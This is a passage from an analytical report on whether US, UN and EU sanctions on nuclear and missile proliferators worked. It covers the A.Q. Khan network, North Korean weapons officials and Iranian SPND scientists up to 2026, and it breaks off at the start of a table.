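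Howard Berman, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the sanctions but called them "belated". Arms Control Today quoted his warning that the network's equipment might still be circulating and that "new suppliers could well spring up to take Khan's place".

The State Department also prepared for the question of whether sanctions of this kind were "really toothless". Its suggested reply began with their value in signaling American opposition and exposing the people involved, before turning to deterrence and frozen assets.

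The sanctions probably worked best as a signal. Musharraf had pardoned Khan, and after Musharraf lost power in 2008, Khan withdrew his confession, saying he had not made it freely. Pakistan would not let American or IAEA investigators question him. An American listing could not replace a trial, but it put on record that the United States still held him responsible. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn interpreted it that way, reporting that Khan's efforts to clear his name through the courts had evidently not impressed Washington.

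### Khan after the listing

On 6 February 2009, less than four weeks after the announcement, the Islamabad High Court declared Khan a "free citizen" and found that the smuggling charges against him could not be proved. He remained subject to undisclosed security measures. Arms Control Today reported that the State Department called the decision "regrettable" and said he was still a serious proliferation risk.

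The United States tried to keep the sanctions from looking like an attack on Pakistan. American diplomats were to tell Pakistan's government about them no earlier than 5 a.m. Washington time on the day of the announcement, and to stress that no government was a target. They gave the IAEA the same assurance. If asked whether Pakistan's government had known about the smuggling, officials were to say that it had denied any involvement and that the United States had no information to refute this. They were to decline to explain why Khan's former laboratory was not on the list.

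This diplomacy had a drawback, because Khan's freedom depended on the Pakistani authorities. Members of Congress saw more promise in using American aid to Pakistan as leverage. Berman suggested that Congress would consider Pakistan's refusal to let outsiders question Khan when it reviewed that aid. Ed Royce, a California Republican, introduced a resolution calling for Pakistan's nonproliferation record to guide American policy, including aid. Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, responded to the wider criticism by saying that the network was broken and that Khan had no access to sensitive facilities.

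If Qureshi was right, Pakistan's control over Khan's access was a more direct safeguard than any freeze on his property abroad. Khan spent the rest of his life in Pakistan, where many people regarded him as a hero for his part in building the bomb. He wrote newspaper columns, led a small political party for about a year and repeatedly challenged in court the limits that Pakistan's security services still placed on his movements. He died in October 2021, and the government gave him a state funeral.

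In March 2025, OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists from many governments, recorded him as dead but still listed by the United States.

### The people left out

The State Department's list omitted parts of the network, including the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, and companies in the United Arab Emirates. The Tinners were all then out on bail after their arrests on suspicion of nuclear smuggling. The only explanation officials gave in the cable was that the department had not sanctioned companies that no longer existed. That could explain the omission of some of the Emirati companies, but not of the Tinners.

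The department prepared to answer "no comment" if reporters asked whether the Tinners had escaped sanctions because they had spied for the United States. Ten days after the announcement, Urs Tinner said in a Swiss television documentary that he had helped the CIA stop the network's assistance to Libya. A Swiss parliamentary report published the same day supported his account, according to Arms Control Today. The report also found that the Swiss government had destroyed the family's files, which included blueprints for an advanced nuclear weapon, and, under American pressure, had spared the Tinners from prosecution for helping a foreign intelligence service.

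Cooperation with the CIA is therefore the most likely reason the Tinners were left off the list, although the US government has not confirmed it. Leaving informers off a sanctions list makes sense, because smugglers who expect lenient treatment have a reason to talk. The Tinners still faced charges of breaking Swiss export law. But the US government's silence made the list less useful as a guide to conduct, because readers who compared it with press accounts of the network could see that a prominent family was missing but could not learn why from the US government.

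### Who came off and who stayed on

Zain was the first to have his sanctions lifted, in July 2011. The State Department's notice, *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011), gives no reason and does not mention a request from him. He faced fewer restrictions than most of the others. He had never been on the SDN List, and his two-year ban on selling to the United States had been due to expire that January. His remaining penalties concerned government contracts and export credit.

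Tahir had played a much larger part. OFAC removed him from the SDN List on 3 April 2015. Its notice, *Non-proliferation Removal* (2015), gives his name and identifying details but no explanation. The penalties under the two statutes remained in place until 2 December 2019, when the State Department granted his request to end them. *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request To Terminate Sanctions* (2019) calls him a "key middleman" in the network but also gives no reasons for the decision.

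Tahir may have been removed from the list because he showed that he had left the trade, because he gave investigators something useful, or because the department concluded that he was no longer dangerous. Other people on the list would draw a different lesson from each explanation, but they had no way of knowing which was correct. Removal can encourage people to change their behaviour only if they have some idea of what behaviour led to it. These notices show that a central figure in a nuclear smuggling network could get off the list in about six years, but they don't show what led to his removal.

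Alguadis and both Griffins, Peter and Paul, were still under American sanctions in early 2026, according to their OpenSanctions entries. Tahir, whom the US government had called a key middleman, was free of sanctions by then. Peter Griffin, who was 90, has claimed that Tahir framed him by forging documents that showed Griffin supplying Libya's nuclear program, as Export Law Blog recounts. His claim may be false, and there could be good reasons for the difference in treatment, such as Griffin never having applied for removal.

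Much less is public about what ud Din, bin Rukiban, Cire and Farooq did after 2009, so there is no good way to tell whether the sanctions affected their careers. Tradefin's only penalty was due to expire after two years, in January 2011. After that date, ud Din and bin Rukiban faced only the penalties on government contracts and export credit.

In May 2026 the US Treasury began to clear old names from the SDN List. The first 76 removals included dead people and members of defunct illicit financial networks, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*. It removed another 84 names that July. Officials check each name with other agencies first, so the end of a network does not guarantee removal. But age cannot be the only reason to reconsider the Khan listings, because the State Department said the network was already defunct on the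 day it announced the sanctions.

### Li Fangwei, a supplier still in business

The Chinese businessman Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a harder test of sanctions because he was still trading when the United States listed him in April 2009, three months after Khan. From Dalian, he sold gyroscopes, graphite and high-strength steel to Iran's missile program, according to Krzyzaniak (2023), in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*. The US government had first penalised his company in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014), and New York prosecutors indicted him the day he was listed. His associates were still doing business in New York as late as 2011, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*. Further sanctions and a $5 million reward for information leading to his arrest or conviction did not close the business, and Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he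 now?*, found that Li and his family were still exporting goods with military uses to Iran. China may have jailed him in 2019, but Krzyzaniak calls the evidence circumstantial. Li's brother told undercover journalists that he could not reach him, and a neighbour said that he was in prison. A Lawfare article, *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, suggests that a secret deal with Washington was the likely reason. American prosecutors allege that, even after this, one of his associates used a company already under US sanctions to supply Iran with missile-grade graphite until September 2022. Li's younger brother owned most of that company and told journalists that its factory was still running. Khan's network, by contrast, had lost a major customer, much of its equipment and its leader's freedom within a few months, years before the United States listed him.

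## UN and other sanctions on North Korean weapons officials, 2009 to 2026

North Korea's weapons program depends on scientists who spend their careers in state institutes, as Iran's does, and on traders who buy parts abroad, as Khan's network did. The UN's 1718 sanctions list includes both. The Security Council authorised the sanctions in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test, but named nobody for almost three years. On 16 July 2009, seven weeks after the second test, its sanctions committee listed five men. According to *UN Adds to North Korea Sanctions List* (Crail, 2009), they were the first North Korean officials the UN had sanctioned.

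### The five men of 2009

The committee gave its reasons in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 16 July 2009 from the Acting Chairman* (2009). Ri Je-son directed the General Bureau of Atomic Energy, the agency in charge of the nuclear program, and Hwang Sok-hwa was one of the bureau's senior managers. Ri Hong-sop had run the Yongbyon nuclear center, where North Korea makes plutonium for its weapons. Yun Ho-jin headed Namchongang, a trading company that bought equipment for enriching uranium. Han Yu-ro headed another trading company, Korea Ryongaksan, and the committee linked him to the ballistic missile program.

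Ri Je-son was promoted to minister of atomic energy industry in April 2014, when he had already been on the UN sanctions list for almost five years. The UN's Panel of Experts, which the Security Council created in 2009 to monitor the sanctions, had recommended in June 2013 that the minister be listed "upon nomination", according to OpenSanctions. Because Ri was already listed, the committee only updated his job title, in July 2014 (UN Security Council, 2014). By June 2023 it described him as a former minister. He was born in 1938, so he may have retired.

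Ri Hong-sop became head of the Nuclear Weapons Institute. On 3 September 2017, hours before the sixth nuclear test, state media published photographs of him beside Kim Jong Un, who was inspecting a peanut-shaped warhead. According to *North Korea’s nuclear scientists take centre stage with H-bomb test*, a Reuters report by Park and Kim, Kim Jong Un had personally given Ri a medal after the fourth test, in January 2016. Two months later, Ri accompanied him to inspect a silver sphere that North Korea called a miniaturised warhead. A professor in Seoul told Reuters that Ri ran the nuclear tests at a working level, but Reuters could not confirm his exact duties. After the 2017 test, Ri attended a celebratory concert with Kim Jong Un, according to North Korea Leadership Watch (2017), a website that follows the country's elite.

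The UN Security Council's *Ri Hong-Sop* (2014) described Ri only as the former director of Yongbyon. The committee did not amend his entry until July 2018, ten months after North Korea's September 2017 nuclear test.

UN nuclear inspectors had known Yun for years before the committee listed him. The Wall Street Journal's *North Korean Pair Viewed as Key to Secret Arms Trade* reports that he appears in footage of a 1992 visit to North Korean nuclear sites by Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA. The United States also sanctioned him the year after his UN listing. Newser's *Behind Secret Global Arms Trade, a North Korean Duo*, a summary of the same report, describes him as doing business openly in China at the time, including with a state-owned company, although the UN listing was binding on China. The UN Security Council (2023) still listed him as Namchongang's director in June 2023, when he would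 have been 78, but the entry may have been out of date.

Far less public information exists about the other two. Hwang had served on the science committee of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international physics center near Moscow, so he had foreign contacts, but it is unclear whether he lost them. The sanctions committee added his date of birth in June 2023, 14 years after listing him. Han's entry was still unchanged in August 2023, when Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission sent a copy of the list to financial firms. It had no date of birth, passport number or address.

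### How the list grew to 80 people

Eight Security Council resolutions and one more committee decision added the other 75 people. The Council usually acted within weeks of a nuclear test or a long-range launch.

| What North Korea had done | Date of UN listing | People added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 16 July 2009 | 5 | 5 |
| Satellite launch on a long-range rocket, 12 December 2012 | 22 January 2013 | 4 | 9 |
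| Third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 7 March 2013 | 3 | 12 |
| Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016, and satellite launch, 7 February 2016 | 2 March 2016 | 16 | 28 |
| Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 30 November 2016 | 11 | 39 |
| Series of ballistic missile launches, early 2017 | 2 June 2017 | 14 | 53 |
| First two tests of an intercontinental missile, 4 and 28 July 2017 | 5 August 2017 | 9 | 62 |
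| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 11 September 2017 | 1 | 63 |
| Third intercontinental missile test, 29 November 2017 | 22 December 2017 | 16 | 79 |
| No new test; smuggling at sea | 30 March 2018 | 1 | 80 |

The UN list then stopped growing. It still had 80 people in April 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *North Korea*, and the committee's later updates appear to have only corrected existing entries. The most recent update, on 13 November 2026, concerned a company that builds statues and monuments abroad, as Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) shows.

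North Korea launched an intercontinental missile in March 2022, its first in more than four years, and Russia and China vetoed new UN sanctions that May. Other governments also added names themselves. The EU listed eight people in April 2022, and an EU diplomat said the missile test had compelled it to act, according to NK News' *European Union sanctions 12 people and entities linked to DPRK weapons program*. The EU's own North Korean list, which is separate from the names it copied from the UN, grew from 41 people in August 2017, according to AP, to 80 by October 2026, according to Yonhap's *EU adds 3 individuals, 4 entities to N. Korea sanctions list* (2026).

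### Why continued testing does not prove that the listings failed

North Korea carried out four more nuclear tests after the UN listed the first five men. This doesn't show that the listings failed, because the Security Council named people in response to tests. A year with many tests would therefore also have many listings, even if each listing did some good.

The intervals are also too short to show an effect. The missiles that North Korea launched in July 2017 had taken years to develop, so listing 14 people that June could hardly have affected them. If losing a buyer in Beijing or a banker in Moscow slowed the program, the effect might have appeared years later, as a test held in 2019 instead of 2018 or never held. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how fast the program would have moved without the sanctions.

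The same reasoning can make the listings look too successful. The 16 names added in December 2017 came just before a four-year pause in intercontinental missile tests. Few people would credit the listings for the pause, since Kim had declared his nuclear force complete that November and announced a halt to testing in April 2018, before his first summit with President Trump. In 2009, within weeks of the first listings, North Korea freed two American journalists and sought direct talks with Washington. Crail reported that Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Asia, linked these moves to the tougher sanctions, saying that talks often appeal to the North Koreans "when they feel the pinch". Cha may have been right, but the Council had also tightened trade and banking restrictions that summer, which would have hurt the government far more than five personal listings.

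By 2017 the effects of sanctioning individuals were even harder to isolate, because the resolutions that named them also banned North Korea's exports of coal and textiles and limited its oil imports. A better test is what happened to the people on the list, which depended greatly on whether they worked in North Korea or abroad.

### Officials at home

North Korea's senior weapons officials enjoy their leader's favour as well as a state salary. Park and Kim quoted Michael Madden, a specialist on the North Korean leadership, as saying that the leader made a point of showing his personal closeness to the weapons scientists. A medal from the leader, shown on state television, probably mattered far more to Ri Hong-sop than a European bank account, which he could never have opened.

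The travel ban also came too late to keep men like Ri from learning abroad. He had already attended seminars in other countries, and Hong Sung Mu, a party official who stood with him beside the warhead in 2017, had studied in central and eastern Europe. Madden called them the last generation to have studied in the old communist world.

Hong's case also shows how much a UN listing depends on diplomacy. In 2017 the Panel of Experts recommended that the UN sanction him for his "key role in the country's nuclear programme". The EU had already sanctioned him in May 2016. When the Council of the EU (2025) updated his entry in December 2025, it still listed him under the EU's own designations rather than those copied from the UN.

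Other officials rose further after they were listed. Ri Pyong Chul was an alternate member of the party's Political Bureau and a senior official in its munitions department when the Council listed him in December 2017. By June 2023 he was a full member of the bureau and a party secretary, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends 16 Entries on Its Sanctions List* (2023). The same update describes Pak Yong Sik, listed in September 2017, as a former member of the party's military commission. There is no sign that sanctions contributed to either change. Kim decides promotions and demotions, and he has no reason to demote a capable official because a foreign government dislikes him.

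A few listed officials traveled to the 2018 Winter Olympics under a UN exemption, or to Russia and China in delegations. The travel ban probably made little difference to most of the others.

### Trade and bank representatives abroad

A representative in Beijing or Havana is much more exposed. He needs a residence permit, a bank account and suppliers willing to meet him, and his host government can take away the first two. In March 2016 the Council ordered states to expel any North Korean diplomat or official they found working for a listed person or organisation. That November it extended the order to anyone working for a North Korean bank.

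The committee's later corrections give some idea of what happened to people after they were listed. In June 2017 the UN listed the Cuba representative of Korea Ryonbong, a North Korean arms company. Eight months later the committee deleted his Cuban address and changed his description to say that he had "served as" the company's representative (United Nations, 2018). In December 2017 the Council listed five men as overseas representatives of North Korean banks, and the June 2023 update describes all five as "former" representatives.

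Host countries may have expelled these men, or their postings may have ended. The Council had given states until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money abroad, and bank representatives were subject to expulsion whether or not they were listed. The departures suggest that sanctions as a whole disrupted the network, but it is harder to say how much the personal listings contributed.

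Some of those listed fared better. Jo Chol Song, listed in August 2017, appears in the 2023 update as a representative of the Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation and a former deputy representative, which looks like a promotion. Kim Tong Chol, one of the five bankers, received a new passport less than eight weeks after his listing. His government evidently wanted him to be able to travel, though this doesn't prove that he used the passport.

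The committee's update lists many alternative spellings that are only different romanizations of the same Korean name, such as Ri Che-son for Ri Je-son, but some representatives used entirely different names. Ra Kyong-su, an official of Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handled payments for arms sales, also used the name Chang Myong Ho. His colleague Ko Tae Hun was also known as Kim Myong Gi, so a bank that screened its customers only for "Ko Tae Hun" would have missed an account under his other name. Kang Mun Kil, who bought nuclear goods for Namchongang, also used the Chinese name Jiang Wen-ji.

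Companies also changed names. The Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), North Korea's main arms dealer, has also traded as Changgwang Sinyong, External Technology General and Korea Kumryong, according to a 2020 U.S. government advisory.

Diplomatic posts offered further protection. North Korea's missile buyers include officials who work from its embassies and trade offices, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Procurement Agents Who Supply Prohibited Components for DPRK Missile Development*. The Panel of Experts identified one such official, Kim Su Gwang, as an agent of North Korea's military intelligence service. He had opened accounts in several EU countries, including some in relatives' names. In January 2026 the UK sanctions list still included him and gave his position as a diplomat at the North Korean embassy in Belarus (UK government, 2026).

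North Korea also kept filling the posts. The UN listed KOMID in April 2009, and in May 2024 the EU sanctioned one of its deputy representatives abroad (Agence Europe, *EU sanctions six individuals and three entities*). SpaceWar reported that another, based in Beijing, had arranged arms deals for Myanmar's air force. The missile program's research academy, also on the UN list, continued to buy abroad. The U.S. Treasury (2023) announced measures that June to restrict its purchases further, and in 2024 it sanctioned a group of Chinese businessmen and companies that had been buying for a North Korean agent named Choe Chol Min, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

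A replacement has to win suppliers' trust and find his own bank, so each departure probably delayed the program and cost it money. A representative recalled to Pyongyang could lose a relatively comfortable life, so in principle he is easier to deter than a warhead designer. But he can't easily turn down a foreign posting or refuse an order to buy carbon fibre, and his main alternative is to defect, which may put relatives at home in danger.

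### The end of the Panel of Experts

Investigators could connect a diplomat in Minsk to accounts in several EU countries largely because the Panel of Experts had the UN's authority to ask governments for records. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. Russia had wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions themselves. The UK government accused Russia of trying to hide its dealings with North Korea, which by then was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine.

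The veto left the sanctions and the committee in place. A speaker at a Security Council meeting in 2025 noted that the committee continues to oversee the sanctions and that all states must still carry them out, according to the United Nations. The committee has also kept correcting entries on its sanctions list, including one man's in September 2024, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2024). It can rely on governments for the information used in these corrections.

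The UN lost an investigator that did not answer to any one government. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. It reported regularly on all the sanctions and suggested names for the list. The committee often ignored these suggestions, as it did with Hong Sung Mu, but it at least had to receive them. A government that wants to list a procurement agent now has to rely on its own intelligence, which Russia and China can reject as partisan.

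Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to fill part of the gap. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team can pool its members' intelligence, publish the names of people and companies, and warn governments about activity on their territory, and no outside government can veto its renewal.

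The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) shows how the team works and what difficulties it faces. Before publishing the report that September, the team notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond. It could estimate only that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad, earning their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most of them are in China and Russia, which do not belong to the team. The report describes a Russian scheme that gives workers student visas to disguise them as students.

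The team relies on its members' information and on public sources, and acknowledges it can't independently verify all the media reports it uses. It can urge a government to investigate but can't require an answer. Its members can still propose names to the UN committee, where Russia or China can block them.

### Ri Song Jin, a missile engineer in Russia

Britain sanctioned Ri Song Jin on 24 February 2025 as a senior engineer deployed to Russia, according to the UK government's *Russia Sanctions* (2025). He had worked as an official in North Korea until his government sent him abroad. Radio Free Asia's *UK, allies sanction North Korean officials linked to Russia troop deployment* (2025) calls him North Korea's top missile engineer and says he has become more prominent in recent years.

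The EU followed on 12 October 2026. It described him as a researcher at the National Aerospace Technology Administration, North Korea's space agency, and an official of the Missile General Bureau. It said he had gone to Russia as a technician to help the Russian military use North Korean missiles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown* (2026). Ten other European countries, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the decision, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026).

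Ri is less vulnerable abroad than a trade representative usually is, because his host wants him there and a European sanction does not oblige Russia to expel him or close his bank account. A UN listing would oblige Russia to do both, but Russia could block it in the committee. If he has no property or plans in Europe, the October decision had almost no effect on him. It may still discourage a third country from inviting him, and it puts on record what the EU believes he did.

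The same EU decision also named two Russians who may have had more to lose. Anna Akinshina runs Samolet, a large property developer that the EU accuses of employing North Korean workers in Vladivostok, and Vladimir Sokolov heads a holding company that promotes joint industrial projects with North Korea. Later that month the United States announced sanctions on two Russians and several people who appeared to be North Korean, according to Reuters' *US issues new North Korea-related sanctions* (2026). A Russian executive can stop hiring North Korean workers if sanctions threaten the business, but Ri probably had no say in whether he went to Russia.

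## US sanctions meant to deter Iranian weapons scientists, 2019 to 2026

Iranian physics graduates probably have more choice of employer than North Korean missile engineers, so the threat of sanctions could in principle affect where they work. On 22 March 2019 the United States tried to use that threat by sanctioning 14 people and 17 organisations connected with SPND, the military research organisation that Fakhrizadeh ran, and publicly warning young Iranian scientists not to work there.

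### What the officials hoped to achieve

SPND has employed as many as 1,500 people, according to the State Department announcement in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*. Some of its research groups study explosives, radiation and lasers, while others work on DNA sequencing, cyber defence or cognitive science. Ten of the 14 people worked or had worked for SPND or one of its groups. Another three were managers at companies that supplied it, and the last, Reza Ebrahimi, had led development of a space rocket based on an Iranian ballistic missile. The American texts mention a role in the Amad Plan for only three of the 14. The Institute for Science and International Security says at least two more, Saeed Borji and Akbar Motallebizadeh, attended an important Amad meeting in August 2003.

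Two officials explained the listings to reporters that day on condition of anonymity, according to the State Department transcript *Senior Administration Officials on Iran* (2019). When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether SPND was still working on nuclear weapons, one official did not directly say yes, but said that parts of SPND seemed to exist to keep weapons scientists busy on projects that Iran could easily turn back into weapons work. AFP's *US sanctions Iran nuclear researchers, warns of future work* (2019) reported that officials acknowledged the nuclear work was in the past.

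They were worried about the staff. Iran had kept both Amad's records and many of its scientists, so it could restart the program if its leaders chose to. The official compared Fakhrizadeh to "some evil version of Robert Oppenheimer" who had kept the Manhattan Project's team together for years after it ended. But scientists retire, and if SPND could not replace them, Iran would gradually lose the ability to build a bomb.

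The officials therefore wanted to "make it hard for SPND to recruit the next generation". They planned to make the 14 people "radioactive internationally" so that younger scientists would stay away. The State Department also told Iran's next generation of scientists in writing that they could either do "noble work" outside weapons programs or join those programs and risk sanctions.

Reporters asked three times what the people just listed would have to do to get off the list. A Treasury official said only that there would be "a very, very high bar", and would not say whether a person would need to leave Iran. The officials were clearer with employees who were not yet listed, advising them to get out of the program.

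Under OFAC's guidance, resignation is a possible ground for removal from the sanctions list. A graduate who had read it might decide to join SPND, gain experience and resign if the United States listed him. The Treasury official's answer made that plan look riskier, which helps deterrence, but it also gave the 14 people already listed little reason to quit.

The warning was also weak because an SPND scientist could hope that Iran would one day negotiate his name off the American list. The second official said that the sanctions were also part of the campaign to bring Iran back to negotiations, and the UN had removed 20 Iranians from its own list in 2016 because their government had made a deal.

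### How a listing could hurt a scientist

The Treasury official predicted that the 14 would struggle to travel abroad because of the stigma of being listed. Executive Order 13382 contains no travel ban, so the sanctions depended on that stigma to limit travel. The official also said the sanctions would give the 14 fewer chances to do research at foreign universities and attend international conferences.

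In practice, foreign institutions would have to impose most of these penalties themselves. If a listed physicist applies for a visiting post at an Italian university, the American listing does not oblige the university to turn him down. But its bank may refuse to pay his stipend for fear of secondary sanctions, its American partners cannot work with him, and its lawyers may decide that hiring him is not worth the trouble. A conference organiser who takes his registration fee has similar worries. The Treasury official told reporters that the international community should keep these people out of conferences and not be fooled by their front companies.

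A listing can also keep a scientist from getting equipment. Pulse Niru, one of the companies listed in 2019, bought advanced technology from Chinese, Russian and other foreign suppliers for its work on particle accelerators and pulsed power. Ruhollah Ghaderi Barmi, a director of one of SPND's groups, had been involved in attempts to buy X-ray equipment abroad. Suppliers who fear secondary sanctions may refuse such orders, and a researcher who cannot replace a broken instrument may fall behind in his field. The lack of equipment harms SPND as much as the researcher, so it would constrain the program even if the listing deterred nobody.

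The threat may be weakest on journals, which the officials did not mention. UNITED24 Media's *Putin’s Sanctioned Daughters Continue to Publish in Western Scientific Journals* counts 76 articles by eight sanctioned Russians in major Western journals after 2022. The Russians are under different sanctions programs from the Iranians, but the count suggests that journals screen authors less carefully than banks screen customers.

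How much a scientist would lose under US sanctions depends on where he wants to go. Ali Bakouei, for example, a physicist linked to SPND, earned his doctorate in Moscow, represented Iran's science ministry among students in Russia and Belarus, and chaired two nanotechnology conferences in Minsk.

 

He had a career abroad to protect, but most of it was in countries that do not enforce American sanctions on Iran. Others had nothing abroad, or claimed to have nothing. According to Tahavori (2025), in *IRGC Generals, Nuclear Scientists*, when the EU sanctioned Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, he authorised the EU to find any assets he had abroad and spend them on coal for European citizens.

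A recruit would also consider how likely he was to be sanctioned. The 14 people on the list equalled about 1% of the State Department's highest figure for SPND's staff. According to *Tehran meeting struck by Israel likely tied to Iran’s atomic bomb plans* (Vaisi, 2026), Washington had sanctioned more than 30 SPND scientists by March 2026, which is about 2% of the same figure. The officials stressed that working-level staff were also at risk. But none of the 12 people whose dates of birth OFAC published was as young as a graduate of 25. The youngest, aged about 30, handled customs paperwork for a supplier, and the youngest scientist was 38.

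A student might not have known that SPND was recruiting him. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a 2016 agreement between a branch of Islamic Azad University in Tehran and a body called the Institute of Applied Physics to equip radiation laboratories, do joint research and help the latter recruit postgraduates. The Institute of Applied Physics had the same address and telephone numbers as SPND, and the man who signed for it appears to be the Ghaderi Barmi whom OFAC listed three years later. By publishing names like his, the United States may have helped some students recognise SPND's cover organisations, but students who did not follow American sanctions notices would have missed the connection.

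Deterrence also depended on scientists having an attractive alternative to weapons work. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored broad sanctions on Iran, foreign banks might still refuse to deal with a physicist who had refused to work for SPND.

### The listings of 2020, 2025 and 2026

In March 2020 the US Commerce Department imposed a milder penalty on five scientists by adding them to its Entity List, which names foreigners who need a licence to receive certain American exports. Listing does not freeze a person's property or expose foreign banks to sanctions, and American law already barred most exports to Iran. In *Constraining Iranian Nuclear Scientists*, Secretary of State Pompeo (2020) said that all five had worked on Amad and still worked for the Iranian government. He again warned Iranian scientists that they had two paths.

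The best known of the five was Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, who had supervised an Amad project on nuclear explosive testing. He had been president of the Islamic Azad University system since 2018. Pompeo's statement spells his name "Teranchi" and gives his birth year as 1956, while the Institute for Science and International Security gives 1965.

The State Department's *Imposition of New U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research* (2025) names the three SPND officials the United States sanctioned on 12 May 2025. Mohammad Reza Mehdipur had already been on the SDN List for six years. In 2019 he ran the Shahid Karimi Group, which works on explosives, and by 2025 he ran SPND's Shahid Chamran Group. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber had taken over the Shahid Karimi Group, although the group and two of its previous heads were under American sanctions. The third official, Ahmad Haghighat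 Talab, was an Amad veteran who coordinated SPND's work with outside nuclear researchers.

Marco Rubio, by then secretary of state, said the May listings were meant to "delay and degrade" SPND's weapons research, according to Rudaw. This was closer to constraining the research than to deterring scientists, the aim officials had described in 2019.

On 1 October 2025 the United States listed 44 people and organisations in support of snapback, according to the State Department's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025). Five were people connected with SPND. Its director, Reza Mozaffarinia, had been under American sanctions since 2013 for his work for the defence ministry. Ali Fuladvand headed its research directorate, and Mohammad Reza Zaghalchi had recently become head of the group that studies neutrons and radiation detection. Ali Kalvand and Bakouei ran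 DamavandTec, a company the State Department accused of helping nuclear experts travel to Russia and trying to buy equipment for SPND.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American sanctions during the war have concentrated on trade and finance. If the United States listed any more weapons scientists in that period, it gave them little prominence. The Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran’s Military and Weapons Programs* announced nine listings after an earlier round on 8 May. The targets were buyers, bankers and companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong. An August statement by the State Department, carried in Mr. Sanctions' *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet on today’s OFAC Iran Sanctions* (2026), described its targets as military officials, weapons buyers, hackers and oil shippers. Al-Monitor's *US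 sanctions 10 over allegedly procuring weapons for Iran* (2026) reported ten more listings in September, again over weapons purchases. The November listings in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) dealt with secret banking networks.

By the time the United States changed targets, Israel was also trying to kill Iranian physicists. The change made sense because a trader in Hong Kong has more to lose from US sanctions than a physicist in Tehran does.

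### Looking for signs of deterrence

No published study has measured whether US sanctions discouraged anyone from joining SPND. Researchers could look at recruitment, resignations, emigration and publications, but each would be hard to interpret.

Recruitment data would be the most direct evidence of deterrence. If the listings worked, SPND would have had fewer good applicants after March 2019 or would have had to pay them more, but it does not publish such figures. It could still fill its senior posts. Seddighi Saber and Zaghalchi both agreed to lead groups already under sanctions, and Hossein Jabal Ameli succeeded Mozaffarinia as head of SPND, which the United States had sanctioned in 2014.

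We can infer little about graduates from these appointments. The men had spent decades in military research, and Mozaffarinia was already on the SDN List, so another listing could have little further effect on him. The eleven scientists whom Israel named after the June 2025 war were 60 years old on average, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. SPND may have been struggling to attract younger people, but it is equally possible that Israel chose senior targets, who tend to be older.

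There are no well-documented cases of scientists leaving SPND because of sanctions. Mehdipur's move from one group to another shows that at least one sanctioned man stayed. A scientist who resigned would have good reason to keep his motives private, and SPND would have little reason to publicize them.

A scientist who emigrates may be leaving weapons work or taking it elsewhere. WWBL reported that Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association has warned that Iranian nuclear scientists might sell their expertise to other states or groups that want nuclear weapons. A count of departures would therefore have to record what the scientists did after they left.

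Publications are easier to count, so a researcher could identify university laboratories linked to SPND and check whether fewer new students appeared as co-authors there after 2019 than in similar laboratories without such links. Fewer new co-authors might mean that students were avoiding SPND, or that they had joined it and could no longer publish. Covid would also distort the figures, because it closed laboratories and borders a year after the first listings.

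Iran's overall capability is also a poor guide. In spring 2026, Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po in Paris judged that Iran still had enough knowledge and uranium to attempt a simple bomb within one to two years, according to Salem and Shalev in *US and Israel are determined to wipe out Iran’s nuclear expertise*. So seven years of listings had not eliminated Iran's expertise. But officials in 2019 were trying to stop the next generation from replacing the last one, and seven years is too short to see whether that worked.

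### How many of the dead were on a list

Israel killed the eleven scientists on its list during the war of June 2025. Accounts differ on how many had been under sanctions. Tahavori counts 13 dead scientists and says four had been sanctioned: Abbasi-Davani, Tehranchi, Borji and Seddighi Saber. But OFAC's notice of the 2019 listings also includes Mansour Asgari and Motallebizadeh, whom he counts as unsanctioned, and Asghar Hashemitabar, whom he leaves out.

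The Institute for Science and International Security says that the Treasury sanctioned Tehranchi in 2019, but he is not among the 13 people in OFAC's notice, and the 14th person listed that day was Ebrahimi. Tehranchi's only confirmed American listing is the Commerce Department's in 2020.

Checking each of the eleven names against the UN and American announcements gives the following result.

| Scientist | First listing | Type of listing |
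|---|---|---|
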